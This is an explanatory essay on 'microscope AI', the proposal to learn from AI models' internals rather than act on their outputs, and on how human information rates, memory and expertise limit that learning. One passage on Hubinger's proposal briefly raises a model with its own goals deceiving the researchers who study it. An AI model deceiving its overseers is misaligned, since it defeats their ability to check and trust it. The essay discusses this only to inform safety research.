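# Human learning speed as the limit on knowledge extracted from AI models

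## What does it mean to learn from a model instead of using it?

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of powerful AI systems without letting those systems act. People train a model on some data, study what it has learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. For example, a chemist could study what a model has learned about molecules and then design one herself. The usual alternative is direct use, which means acting on a model's outputs without first learning why they are right. The chemist would be using the model directly if she asked it for a molecule and synthesised the one it suggested.

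Under this proposal, somebody must understand what the model has learned before anybody acts on it, so the gain is limited by how fast people can absorb, check and apply what they find. This is the human step between model and result, and using the model directly mostly avoids it.

### What is inside a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers write the training procedure, which adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well on its data. They don't write the weights themselves, and mostly they don't know what any given weight is for. When someone feeds in a sentence or a CT scan, the model uses the weights to compute many intermediate numbers, called activations, and finally an answer. The weights and activations together are the model's internals. *On Optimism for Interpretability*,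 by Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a stake in the matter, points out that researchers with access to a model can read every one of these numbers. But the numbers come without labels explaining what they represent.

Interpretability research tries to supply the labels by stating in human terms what the internals represent and compute. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a car or a wheel, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the vast majority of neurons in language models turned out to be a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. A network can store more ideas than it has neurons by spreading each idea over many of them. Researchers now separate these ideas with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a large dictionary of directions,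 using only a few at a time. This restriction pushes each direction towards representing one thing, and a direction that does is called a feature. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, including one for musical genres that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

Many of a model's features represent things everybody already knows, so finding a feature doesn't always teach people something new. For microscope AI, a concept is a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and that one learner can teach to another, and the valuable concepts are those that no person has yet. There is some reason to think models contain them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A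 person might use simple carries, but the network used a method built from Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "concept" more loosely, to mean any reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. They add that some concepts may have no natural human description. If so, part of what a model has learned could be useful to the model but never reach people, however fast they learn.

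### Where the proposal came from

The idea goes back to Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and people around him. Olah credits a colleague, Nick Cammarata, with the name. The standard account is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's thinking. Olah objected that people worried about AI had simply accepted that somebody must build agents, systems that take actions in the world, despite the dangers. One could instead train a model that only predicts, and look inside it. Hubinger's post contrasts Google Translate, which is useful for its output, with an imaginary interface that would let people see all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate.

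Seven months later, in May 2020, Hubinger turned this into a procedure in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Researchers would train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, while using interpretability tools to check that the model isn't performing any optimisation (roughly, searching for whatever best achieves some goal). A model with its own goals could deceive the people studying it. They would then use the same kind of tools to learn what the model has learned, and let that guide human decisions. Hubinger was not sure that anyone can separate models that optimise from models that don't, because a model good enough to answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably has to run some sort of search.

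He was also unsure whether the proposal could compete. Training good predictors seemed feasible to him in 2020, but he could not say how much work it would take to extract their knowledge. He called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark" because better human understanding, without AI agents, might not be enough for the jobs people would otherwise give to agents. He thought it depended on the job. When the work is a small number of big decisions, like running a company or directing AI research, keeping a human in the loop is cheap, and a better-informed human might be enough. Microscope AI doesn't help much with large numbers of small decisions, each worth too little to hire someone for, though people might use what they learn from it to build safer systems for that work.

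By Hubinger's account, Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and put most of his hopes on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. He thought microscopes might last a while if the leading AI project had a long lead and could move slowly. He also guessed that concepts inside models would get clearer as models approached human ability, then become alien once models passed it. That would be a problem for microscopes, because they are meant for learning those later concepts.

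Sharkey and colleagues describe a milder version of microscope AI, a research method that does not require anyone to give up AI agents. Researchers train a network to model a data set, then use interpretability to find out which predictors it discovered, some of which may be new to science. They say that versions of this method already work, citing among others a study that taught chess grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero. They also say that most scientists cannot use it yet, because it requires knowledge of machine learning, interpretability and the scientific field being studied, and few people have all three.

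Goodfire predicts that extracting insights from superhuman models will be "one of the primary ways we do science". As an early sign, it reports that its researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Biologists already knew the answer, which makes this a good test of the tools but not yet a new finding in biology.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) challenge the idea of learning about the world from models. In *From Observation to Insight*, they argue that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on planetary orbits and then probed them. The models predicted the trajectories accurately but had not learned Newton's mechanics. Someone who understood such a model perfectly would learn tricks for predicting orbits, but no physics.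 Posner and colleagues grant that results are mixed, since sparse autoencoders do recover known binding sites from protein models. But the orbit experiment shows that a correct account of what a model has learned can still be false as an account of reality, so somebody has to check it against the world.

### Five steps from model to result

Taking one concept from a model's internals to a useful result involves five steps:

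1. Find it, among millions of features that mostly stand for familiar things.
2. State it, in words, formulas or worked examples.
3. Absorb it, which means that a person learns it well enough to use it on new cases.
4. Verify it, which means establishing that it is true, whether or not anyone understands why.
5. Act on it, by changing a treatment, a design or a plan.

The order can vary. A sensible laboratory would do some verifying before it asked anyone to spend months learning something that might be false.

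Machines can already do much of the finding, stating and verifying. In *Glyph* (2026), Holland, Kumar and colleagues used software to extract 4,285 features from the internals of models that compress abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. The software tested each feature against 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years later. Because this made 604,185 pairs, they set a strict significance threshold of 0.05 divided by 604,185, or about 8 in 100 million. The software found 4,463 associations that passed, involving 397 features, and drafted a clinical description for each of these features. It then repeated the tests on other patients, and 69% of the associations held up in one further group and 74% at a second site. A third site had too few laboratory results to test the laboratory associations, but 55% of the others held up there.

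This is impressive, but it is only part of verification. Holland and colleagues warn that diagnosis codes contain errors and that an association may reflect how hospitals work rather than how a disease works. The software also produces only a list of 397 items. A radiologist still has to learn an item to recognise it in a scan or use it to reason about a patient the software has never seen.

Automation is also moving into the research itself. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that uses a library of 32 methods to investigate the insides of models on its own, leaving people with "defining the scientific question and evaluating its outcomes". Barez and colleagues think current model sizes make some automation unavoidable, but that human judgement remains essential.

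Absorption, by contrast, cannot be automated, because it consists of a person learning something. It can be skipped, though, and Olah's version allowed for that: the insights could inform actions "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". Skipping it removes the speed limit but also much of the point, since people would then be acting on statements they do not understand, which is direct use with an extra stage. That might still be safer than running an agent, because a fixed statement does not change while people test it. But the safety would depend on the extraction software and the tests rather than on anyone's understanding.

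In the strict form of microscope AI, a person makes the decisions, but machines can carry them out.

### Latency and throughput

"How fast can people learn from models?" conflates two quantities. Latency is the time one concept takes to go from discovery to use, and throughput is the number of concepts that do so in a given time.

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert needs three months to absorb a concept and that the other steps take no time. One expert then learns four concepts a year, and a hundred experts working in parallel on different concepts learn 400. Each concept still takes three months, however many experts there are. In general, if *N* experts each need *L* years per concept, their throughput is *N*/*L* concepts a year (here, 100/0.25 = 400) and the latency is *L* years.

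The latency of a concept is the total time it spends in the five steps, plus any waiting between them. The throughput of the whole process is that of its slowest step. If software finds 10,000 concepts a year and the experts absorb 400, the other 9,600 join a queue. Faster software makes the queue longer, but software could also help by picking out the 400 concepts most worth learning. With a queue this long, good selection may help more than a modest gain in learning speed.

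The figure of 400 also somewhat overstates what people can learn. Those concepts are spread across a hundred people, four each, which is a problem if the value lies in combining them. And if each concept builds on the one before, experts have to learn them in sequence, so a chain of ten takes two and a half years however many experts are available. More money can fairly easily increase the number of concepts learned in a year, but it does much less to shorten the time a sequence takes. That delay is the main problem when a result is needed soon, as with a treatment for people who are ill now.

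### Internals, behaviour and outputs

People can also learn from a model without looking inside it. A Go player who replays a program's games and starts to copy its openings is learning from behaviour. She sees what the program does in many positions and has to guess the rule. A student who reads a chatbot's explanation of a theorem is learning from outputs, in which the model has already put the idea into words. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study, by contrast, were learning concepts that researchers had extracted from the model's internals.

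The literature doesn't always distinguish between learning from a model and using it. Sharkey and colleagues' examples of microscope AI include a project that used a language model to turn psychology articles into a causal graph and then produce hypotheses from it. On that description, people read the model's outputs and didn't need to examine its internals.

The route matters because evidence about one does not carry over to the others. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs can run radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. So a player who extracts a good rule from a program's games may not have found the program's own rule, and her success does not show that anyone could have read that rule from the weights. A model's explanation of its reasoning is also an output, and it may not match the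 calculation that produced the answer. A student can still learn something true from an explanation that doesn't match, but that isn't evidence about what people can learn from the model's internals.

The speeds differ too, because the routes contain different steps. People can study a program's games at once, without waiting for an interpretability team to find a concept and state it, but those who read the team's explanation don't have to work out the concept from examples. So if Go players improve quickly after a strong program appears, that is good evidence about how fast people absorb patterns from examples, but not about how long it takes to extract a concept from a network. Slow progress in learning from a network's internals might only mean that the tools are poor, and that people would learn quickly if they were told clearly what to learn.

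## How much information can a person take in and keep?

Even if every concept in a model came with a clear explanation in plain English, people would still have to read and remember the explanations. Researchers have estimated how fast people can take in and retain information from how fast they type, talk and memorise playing cards, and from how much they end up knowing. None of the people in these studies was learning from an AI model, but the estimates matter whether people learn from a model's internals, behaviour or outputs, because all of it has to come in through their eyes or ears.

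### What a bit is

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers can single out one of four possibilities, and *n* can single out one of 2ⁿ. An answer that was more likely beforehand carries less information. In general, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, and entropy is the average over all possible outcomes, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 gives only about 0.08 bits because its result is easy to predict.

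The number of bits in a message depends on who receives it. A sentence carries no information for a reader who could have predicted every word.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. It introduces the idea with Twenty Questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰ things, or about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have chosen from about a million things in the few seconds allowed for thinking. That is 20 bits in a few seconds, or at most 10 bits per second.

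Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is very predictable, and anybody who has read "the end of the senten" knows which letter comes next. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, studied this in 1951, and the usual estimate is that English contains only about one bit per character, compared with the five or six bits each keystroke would carry if a keyboard's dozens of keys were all equally likely. So the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

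The calculation ignores differences that don't matter to the task, such as whether a finger hits a key after 91 or 92 milliseconds. It also describes an expert typist. In a study of 168,000 volunteers, the average speed was 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic.

Perhaps the typist's fingers are the problem. To check this, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks where people only have to perceive and remember. In one of them, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder needed 5.5 seconds to inspect his, which gives 65/5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. A shuffled pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds. These are some of the rates they collected:

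| Task | Bits per second | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 4.9 | Digits that a record holder recalled after five minutes of study |
| Typing English | 10 | Keystrokes by an expert |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | Arrangements of the cube, held for a few seconds |
| Listening to English | 13 | Words that an audience can follow comfortably |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 | Card orders that a champion recalled at least five minutes later |
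| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters that a reader's eyes cover |
| Talking, in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables that speakers produce |
| Recognising drawings | 30–50 | Objects that people name after a half-second glimpse |

The senses take in information far faster than people use it. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the six million colour-sensitive cells in a human eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. Behaviour uses about one bit in every 100 million that arrive. Nobody knows why the rest of the brain is so slow, though part of the answer is that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another.

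### Objections to the figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and J. A. Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites the reply as an example of how Zheng and Meister's claim has upset people. But Sauerbrei also told the newspaper that he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Reading an explanation of a concept is a conscious task, so his objection hardly applies to that.

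Unconscious learning might matter more for somebody who learns from examples. A radiologist who looks at 10,000 scans may learn to recognise something that she can't describe, and may take it in faster than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which partly rewired their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even perfect learning would have gained them only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. One might reply that a preference for vertical lines is an extremely simple thing to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much the radiologist learns from her scans.

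 They accept that unconscious learning could in principle get around the limit, but know of no convincing account of how.

The other difficulty is that some of the rates in the table are three or four times higher than 10 bits per second. The figure for talking comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), which found that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits per second. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. Speakers whose syllables carry less information talk faster. Reaching 39 bits per second takes about eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, and about five at 8 bits each.

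Zheng and Meister estimate that a person following a lecture in English takes in only 13 bits per second, compared with the 39 that Coupé and colleagues calculate for speech. Much of the gap comes from how the two calculations treat predictability, so it doesn't mean that people talk three times faster than they can listen. The 39 bits include a lot of redundancy, as Coupé and colleagues acknowledge, and the true rate is lower.

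For reading, Zheng and Meister use the same one bit per letter as for typing and still get 28 to 45 bits per second, because people read faster than they type. People can skim even faster, at about 60 letters a second, but then they understand less. So "10 bits per second" is best read as "somewhere between 5 and 50". Even 50 is tiny next to the billion bits per second that the senses take in, and none of the conclusions below depends on where in that range the true rate falls.

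### Taking in is not keeping

Someone who took in 10 bits per second for a working year of 2,000 hours would receive 10 × 3,600 × 2,000 = 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes. At reading speed, the total would be 25 to 40 megabytes. These figures are upper limits on what a person takes in, and people keep much less. A typist can copy a chapter and remember little of it that evening, and the card champion has to remember the pack only for minutes.

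The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 how much information people hold in long-term memory. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) describe his methods in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. In one, he calculated how long a random code for each picture would have to be to match people's accuracy at recognising pictures they had seen before. This gave a range of 10 to 14 bits per picture, and later studies of the same kind fall within it. All his methods gave a total of around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Hunter criticised the estimate in 1988, and Landauer replied that he had estimated how much people remember, not what their minds are capable of.

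Landauer's estimate of a billion bits means that people keep roughly one bit for every second they are awake, since fifty years of 16-hour waking days contain about a billion seconds. At that rate, a person keeps about 0.9 megabytes from a working year instead of 9.

Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar estimate for language alone. They measure what someone has learned by how much her uncertainty has fallen. Their best guess is that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, of which 12 million are the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms. The sounds of the words take another 400,000 bits, and grammar takes about 700. Spread over 18 years, the total is nearly 2,000 bits a day, with a plausible range of about 120 to 6,200.

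At 10 bits per second, a person would take in 2,000 bits in a little over three minutes. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a child learns many other things in a day, and Mollica and Piantadosi leave out parts of language that they couldn't measure. Still, it suggests that the speed at which information arrives doesn't limit a child's learning.

The brain also has enough room to store what a person takes in. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second nonstop for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They put the capacity of the connections between brain cells at up to 50 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much, although they call that capacity figure a vast overestimate.

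### Does this limit what people can learn from AI?

There is a simple argument that human learning speed limits how much knowledge people can extract from AI models. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A person who takes in 9 megabytes a year would need about 22,000 years to take in all the weights. By this argument, people can't learn what the model knows.

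The argument fails because nobody needs to learn the weights. A useful concept may be very short. For example, Holland and colleagues' software tested 604,185 pairs of features and diagnoses and found 4,463 associations. Identifying one of the tested pairs takes about 19 bits, since 2¹⁹ is about 524,000. A doctor who already understood every feature and diagnosis could therefore receive one association in about two seconds, and all 4,463 in under two and a half hours.

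No doctor could actually learn them in an afternoon, because no doctor starts out understanding the features. Similarly, a ten-page explanation of a new idea in mathematics might contain 5,000 words, or 25,000 characters. At one bit per character and 10 bits per second, a reader would need about 42 minutes to take it in, but she may well need days before she can use the idea on a problem she hasn't seen. Mastering a whole field takes years of practice. So 10 bits per second is an upper limit, and people usually learn difficult things far more slowly.

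Prior knowledge greatly reduces the information a person needs to learn a word. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a word's meaning as a position in a space with about 300 dimensions, and estimate that it takes about one bit per dimension to locate it. Learning a meaning from scratch therefore takes about 300 bits. A learner who already has all 40,000 concepts, and only needs to find out which one goes with the word, needs about 15 bits (log₂ 40,000 ≈ 15.3), or a twentieth as much.

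*Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* reports a similar effect in recordings of the same texts in English, French and Spanish. Second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables for the same text, so they conveyed substantially less information per second. The study measured speech rather than learning, but it shows that a person's speed varies with the material.

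Experts also get around a limit on how much they can hold in mind at once. People can remember only four to seven unrelated words or signs in sequence, according to *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*. They cope with ordinary speech by chunking, or combining sounds into words, and words into larger units, as fast as they arrive. Training lets people do the same with other familiar patterns, handling each as a single item. A beginner in chemistry sees a benzene ring as six carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and the bonds between them, which is too much to hold in mind. A chemist sees it as one item and can still think about what's attached to it.

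Chunks let a short message call up a lot of detail that the listener has already stored, but they don't raise the number of bits per second. They help when a concept from a model is a new combination of familiar ideas, and much less when it is unlike anything people know, because somebody has to build the chunk first. If Olah is right that concepts become alien once models pass human ability, the most valuable concepts will also be the slowest to learn.

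When a person has to read a model's output, using the model directly doesn't remove the limit, but there is usually less to read. A chemist can order a molecule using its formula, which fits on one line, though she may need a month to understand why the molecule should work. If the output goes straight to a machine that makes the molecule, she doesn't have to read anything.

### A dictionary with 30 million entries

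Reading speed becomes a serious problem when there is a lot to read. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one model. If each had a short description and a researcher spent one minute on it, she would need at least 500,000 hours, or 250 working years of 2,000 hours. If a small model holds a billion concepts, as Amodei thinks it may, she would need more than 8,000 years.

At 10 bits per second, a person can take in 600 bits in one minute, or about 120 words of English. That is long enough to read a description, but hardly long enough to learn a new concept. No one could remember all 30 million entries, which is 750 times the number of words and idioms in an adult's vocabulary, and those took 18 years to learn. A team of 250 people could read the whole dictionary in a year, but each of them would have seen only 120,000 entries, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

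A dictionary also covers only the individual features. To find out how a model arrived at an answer, researchers have to trace which features influenced which others, separately for different prompts. If we assume for illustration that tracing one short prompt takes two hours, a researcher could trace 1,000 in a working year, a negligible share of the prompts that people give a popular model. Systems like Mechanist could do much of the tracing, but a person would still have to read the results.

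So what people read matters much more than how fast they read it. Suppose that 3,000 of the 30 million features, or one in 10,000, stand for something new and useful. A researcher who reads 120,000 entries at random in a year will find about 12 of them. If she doubles her reading speed, she will find about 24. Suppose instead that software first removes 99% of the dictionary but keeps all the useful features. One entry in 100 is now useful, and she finds about 1,200 a year at her old speed. Even if the software also removes half the useful features, she still finds about 600.

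Human perception already relies on this kind of filtering, and Zheng and Meister suggest that devices for blind people should use it too. A computer would pick out the important objects and people in a scene and describe them aloud, which takes only a few bits per second. A device that did this was already practical in 2018. Engineers have also tried to restore sight by implanting electrodes in the eye and sending in signals from a camera, but after decades of work, the patients remain legally blind.

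The difficulty is knowing what to select, because microscope AI is supposed to find concepts that nobody has yet, and nobody knows which questions lead to those. Selection is easy when people know what they're looking for. A chemist who wants to know what a model has learned about toxicity can search for it and ignore everything else. Even in a dictionary of 30 million features, 25 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find any one of them, since 2²⁵ is about 34 million.

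Software can look for signs that a feature is worth studying. Holland and colleagues' software, for example, kept only features that predicted later illness. But doctors may already know many of these features under other names. A filter can also discard the best concept in the model if its usefulness doesn't show up in the tests people thought to run. If another AI model does the filtering, people have to trust it about everything it discards.

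## How long does it take to become an expert?

People still have to learn the concepts that remain after filtering. Psychologists have measured learning times ranging from one minute for a single visual cue to more than 23,000 hours for chess. Nobody in these studies was learning from an AI model, but the studies help to predict how long an expert would need to learn one new concept.

### What a chess master knows

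Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied three players, ranging from a novice to a master. In one task, a player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In the other, the player copied a position that stayed in view. Chase and Simon noted when each player glanced back at the position or paused, and assumed that pieces placed in one burst formed a chunk, a group that belonged together in the player's mind. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later study, closely reproduced the results and concluded that a two-second pause reliably marks the boundary between two chunks.

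A chess master can rebuild a position from a real game almost perfectly after looking at it for a few seconds. Most of this advantage over other people disappears when the pieces are placed at random, so it must come mostly from recognising familiar groups of pieces rather than from a better memory in general. Recognising a group also reminds masters of what they know about similar positions, which is how they can play well with only five minutes for a whole game.

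Chase and Simon made an order-of-magnitude estimate that a chess master knows around 50,000 patterns, roughly the number of words an educated adult knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding later disputed this figure. The masters in *Expert Chess Memory* used much larger chunks than the master in Chase and Simon's 1973 study. One proposed explanation is that masters store large templates of whole positions as well as small groups of pieces.

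If the figure of 50,000 patterns is about right and a master learns them in ten years, the master learns about 14 a day. A child who learns 40,000 words and idioms in 18 years learns about six a day. Neither pace is especially fast. Becoming an expert takes years mainly because there is so much to learn.

### Ten thousand hours

Simon and Chase also estimated that a master has spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours on chess, and a strong club player between 1,000 and 5,000. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, describe how this work led to a much stronger claim. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) compared violinists at a music academy and found that the best had spent more time practicing alone. They argued that differences in performance come from differences in deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to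 improve performance, which usually take effort and aren't much fun. In their view, inherited differences affect motivation and general energy, but not the mental abilities that a skill requires.

Deliberate practice is so tiring that people can do it for only a few hours a day. At three hours a day, every day, 10,000 hours takes just over nine years. An employer can't speed this up by asking a trainee to practise for twelve hours a day.

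Gobet and Campitelli tested these ideas with a questionnaire that 104 Argentinian players filled in, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. They could work out how long 34 of them had practised before reaching master level:

| Kind of practice | Mean hours | Fastest player | Slowest player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4,325 | 728 | 16,120 |
| With others, including tournaments | 6,727 | 1,612 | 14,196 |
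| Total | 11,053 | 3,016 | 23,608 |

The slowest chess player to become a master needed eight times as many hours of practice as the fastest, and some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. These figures are rough because players had to recall, years later, how much they had practised each week. But their errors would have to be very large to produce an eightfold difference, and public records also show that some players learn fast. Magnus Carlsen hardly played until he was eight and was a grandmaster at 13.

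Gobet and Campitelli also fitted an equation to the players' ratings:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of group practice) + 168 if the player ever had a coach

Each tenfold increase in practice goes with the same gain of 243 points. Going from 100 hours to 1,000 takes 900 hours, and the next 243 points take another 9,000. In this equation, having a coach goes with a gain of 168 points, the same as practising nearly five times as long (10^(168/243) ≈ 4.9), though keen players may be more likely to hire one. Practice and coaching together account for about 36% of the variation in ratings.

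Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence and concluded that deliberate practice is important but not necessarily the largest part of expertise. A 2014 meta-analysis led by Macnamara found that practice explains less than its advocates claimed. So 10,000 hours is a reasonable average for chess masters, but some players reach that level with less practice and others practice that long without reaching it.

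Microscope AI mostly avoids the time needed to train an expert from scratch by starting with people who are already experts. They would need that long again only if a model's knowledge amounted to a whole new field, with tens of thousands of unfamiliar patterns.

### Seven attempts at a skill

Learning one piece of a subject is much faster than becoming an expert in it. *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students in mathematics, science, languages and computer science. Educational software recorded each attempt, or "practice opportunity", along with the skill it required, such as finding the area of a circle.

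They measured progress in log odds. If a student has a probability *p* of answering correctly, the log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, summarise the typical values: a student gets 65% right at the first opportunity, and each further opportunity adds 0.09 to the log odds. To reach 80%, the student therefore needs:

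[ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.65/0.35)] / 0.09 = (1.39 − 0.62) / 0.09 ≈ 8.5 opportunities

Koedinger and colleagues' own figure is about seven opportunities. The small difference is probably because 65% and 0.09 are medians across 27 datasets, and a calculation from medians doesn't always give the median result. Reaching 95% would take about 26 opportunities at the same rate, and more if progress slows.

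In the study, students differed a lot in where they started but little in how fast they improved. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needs about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, while one at the 75th percentile needs four. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles for learning rate need eight and seven. Learning rates vary about seven times as much between skills as between students. If this holds for experts, choosing concepts that are easy to learn would save more time than choosing people who learn quickly.

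Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found the same pattern in over 15,000 students using MATHia, a mathematics tutor. They work for MATHia's maker, Carnegie Learning, but they used ordinary classroom data and the effect was clear. Their students improved faster, at 0.16 to 0.48 per opportunity depending on the topic, so going from 65% to 80% would take between two and five opportunities. Chemistry students at two-year colleges also varied in what they knew at the start but hardly at all in how fast they learned, according to *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which analysed more than 612,000 of their interactions with online courseware.

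Lee and colleagues dispute the claim that everyone learns at nearly the same speed. They fitted the same statistical model to 26 of the original 27 data sets, but in some of their analyses they counted only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. In the typical data set, the spread in learning rates then more than doubled. One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a straight line through hundreds of attempts is flatter than a line through ten. Software also stops giving practice to students who have mastered a skill, which leaves struggling students with the longest records. These results make the claim of nearly equal speed doubtful, but the estimate that learning a skill takes a handful of attempts is better supported. The median learning rate rose from 0.088 to 0.126 when they used only the early attempts, and at 0.126 a student needs about six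 attempts to reach 80%.

Justin Skycak's *Critique of Paper* raises a different problem. The measured learning rate describes what students gain from practice and omits what they learned from the explanation before it. Two students can therefore have the same rate even if one learned much more from the explanation and needed far fewer problems. This omission matters a great deal for experts, who may learn most of a new concept from a good explanation and need practice only to become reliable.

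The students also had good conditions for learning. Koedinger says in Carnegie Mellon University's *the myth of the fast learner* that they were answering questions and getting immediate feedback. A scientist who applies a new concept in a laboratory may wait weeks to find out whether she got it right.

### One minute with a diagram

Egg farmers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but male and female chicks look almost identical on the day they hatch. Professional chick sexers open the chick's vent and look for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed professionals for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, who said they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy. They needed two to six years to reach their best performance, which was over 99% accuracy at nearly 1,000 chicks an hour.

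Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that much of this skill was simple. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 pictures. They saw that the bump in those areas was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They then wrote a one-page sheet, with sketches, that explained where to look and what shape to look for.

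Novices got 60.5% of the pictures right before spending about a minute reading the sheet, and 84% afterwards. A group who took the test twice without reading the sheet did slightly worse the second time, so the gain didn't come from practice. Five professionals averaged 72% on the same pictures. After reading the sheet, the novices also found the same pictures hard as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

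The novices had not become better than the professionals at the real job. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and professionals are used to live birds, which they can squeeze gently to make the bump clearer. After adjusting for how common each type is, the professionals' score rises to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. Even 90% would be too low for a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a sexer one cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At 90% accuracy, a sexer would have lost about $2.60 on every hundred birds. To break even, a sexer had to get 35 of every 36 birds right, or just over 97%.

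One minute was enough to learn a cue, but a professional needed months to reach a useful standard and years to learn the rare cases. Much of the later training covered birds that don't show the usual cue. Biederman and Shiffrar think an album of rare types would have shortened this training considerably, because trainees spent much of it waiting for unusual birds to turn up.

The minute also doesn't include the time it took to find the cue. People had bred chickens for centuries before Japanese researchers discovered, in the late 1920s, how to tell the chicks apart. Biederman had looked at the same pictures occasionally for almost twenty years without finding the difference. Once he knew it, he could teach it in a minute because the novices could already see whether something bulges and only needed to learn where to look. This is like learning a new word for something familiar, which takes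 far less information than learning a new meaning.

Biederman and Shiffrar give another example of a rule that one sentence can teach: in the drawings they used, Warsaw Pact tanks have turrets with a completely rounded rear. But they warn that people find it extraordinarily difficult to learn rules that combine independent details, such as "six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover". Neural networks can learn such rules easily, so many concepts in a model may be harder to teach than the tank rule. A feature that depends on a dozen weak signs at once, for example, could be hard to teach even with a perfect description.

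### Reaching the frontier and staying there

An expert can learn a new concept quickly only because of what she already knows, and acquiring that background is getting harder. As a field advances, each generation must learn more before it can add anything, which the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) called the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working in teams. Jones found signs of all three among inventors, whose age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all increased over time.

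Longer training shortens the career that follows. Someone who reaches the frontier at 30 and retires at 65 has 35 years to use what she knows, and five more years of training would take away a seventh of them. Specialisation creates a different problem for microscope AI. A model trained on a whole field may contain concepts that connect several specialities, and perhaps no single person is ready to understand them. An early example is the shortage, noted by Sharkey and colleagues, of scientists who know machine learning and interpretability as well as their own subject.

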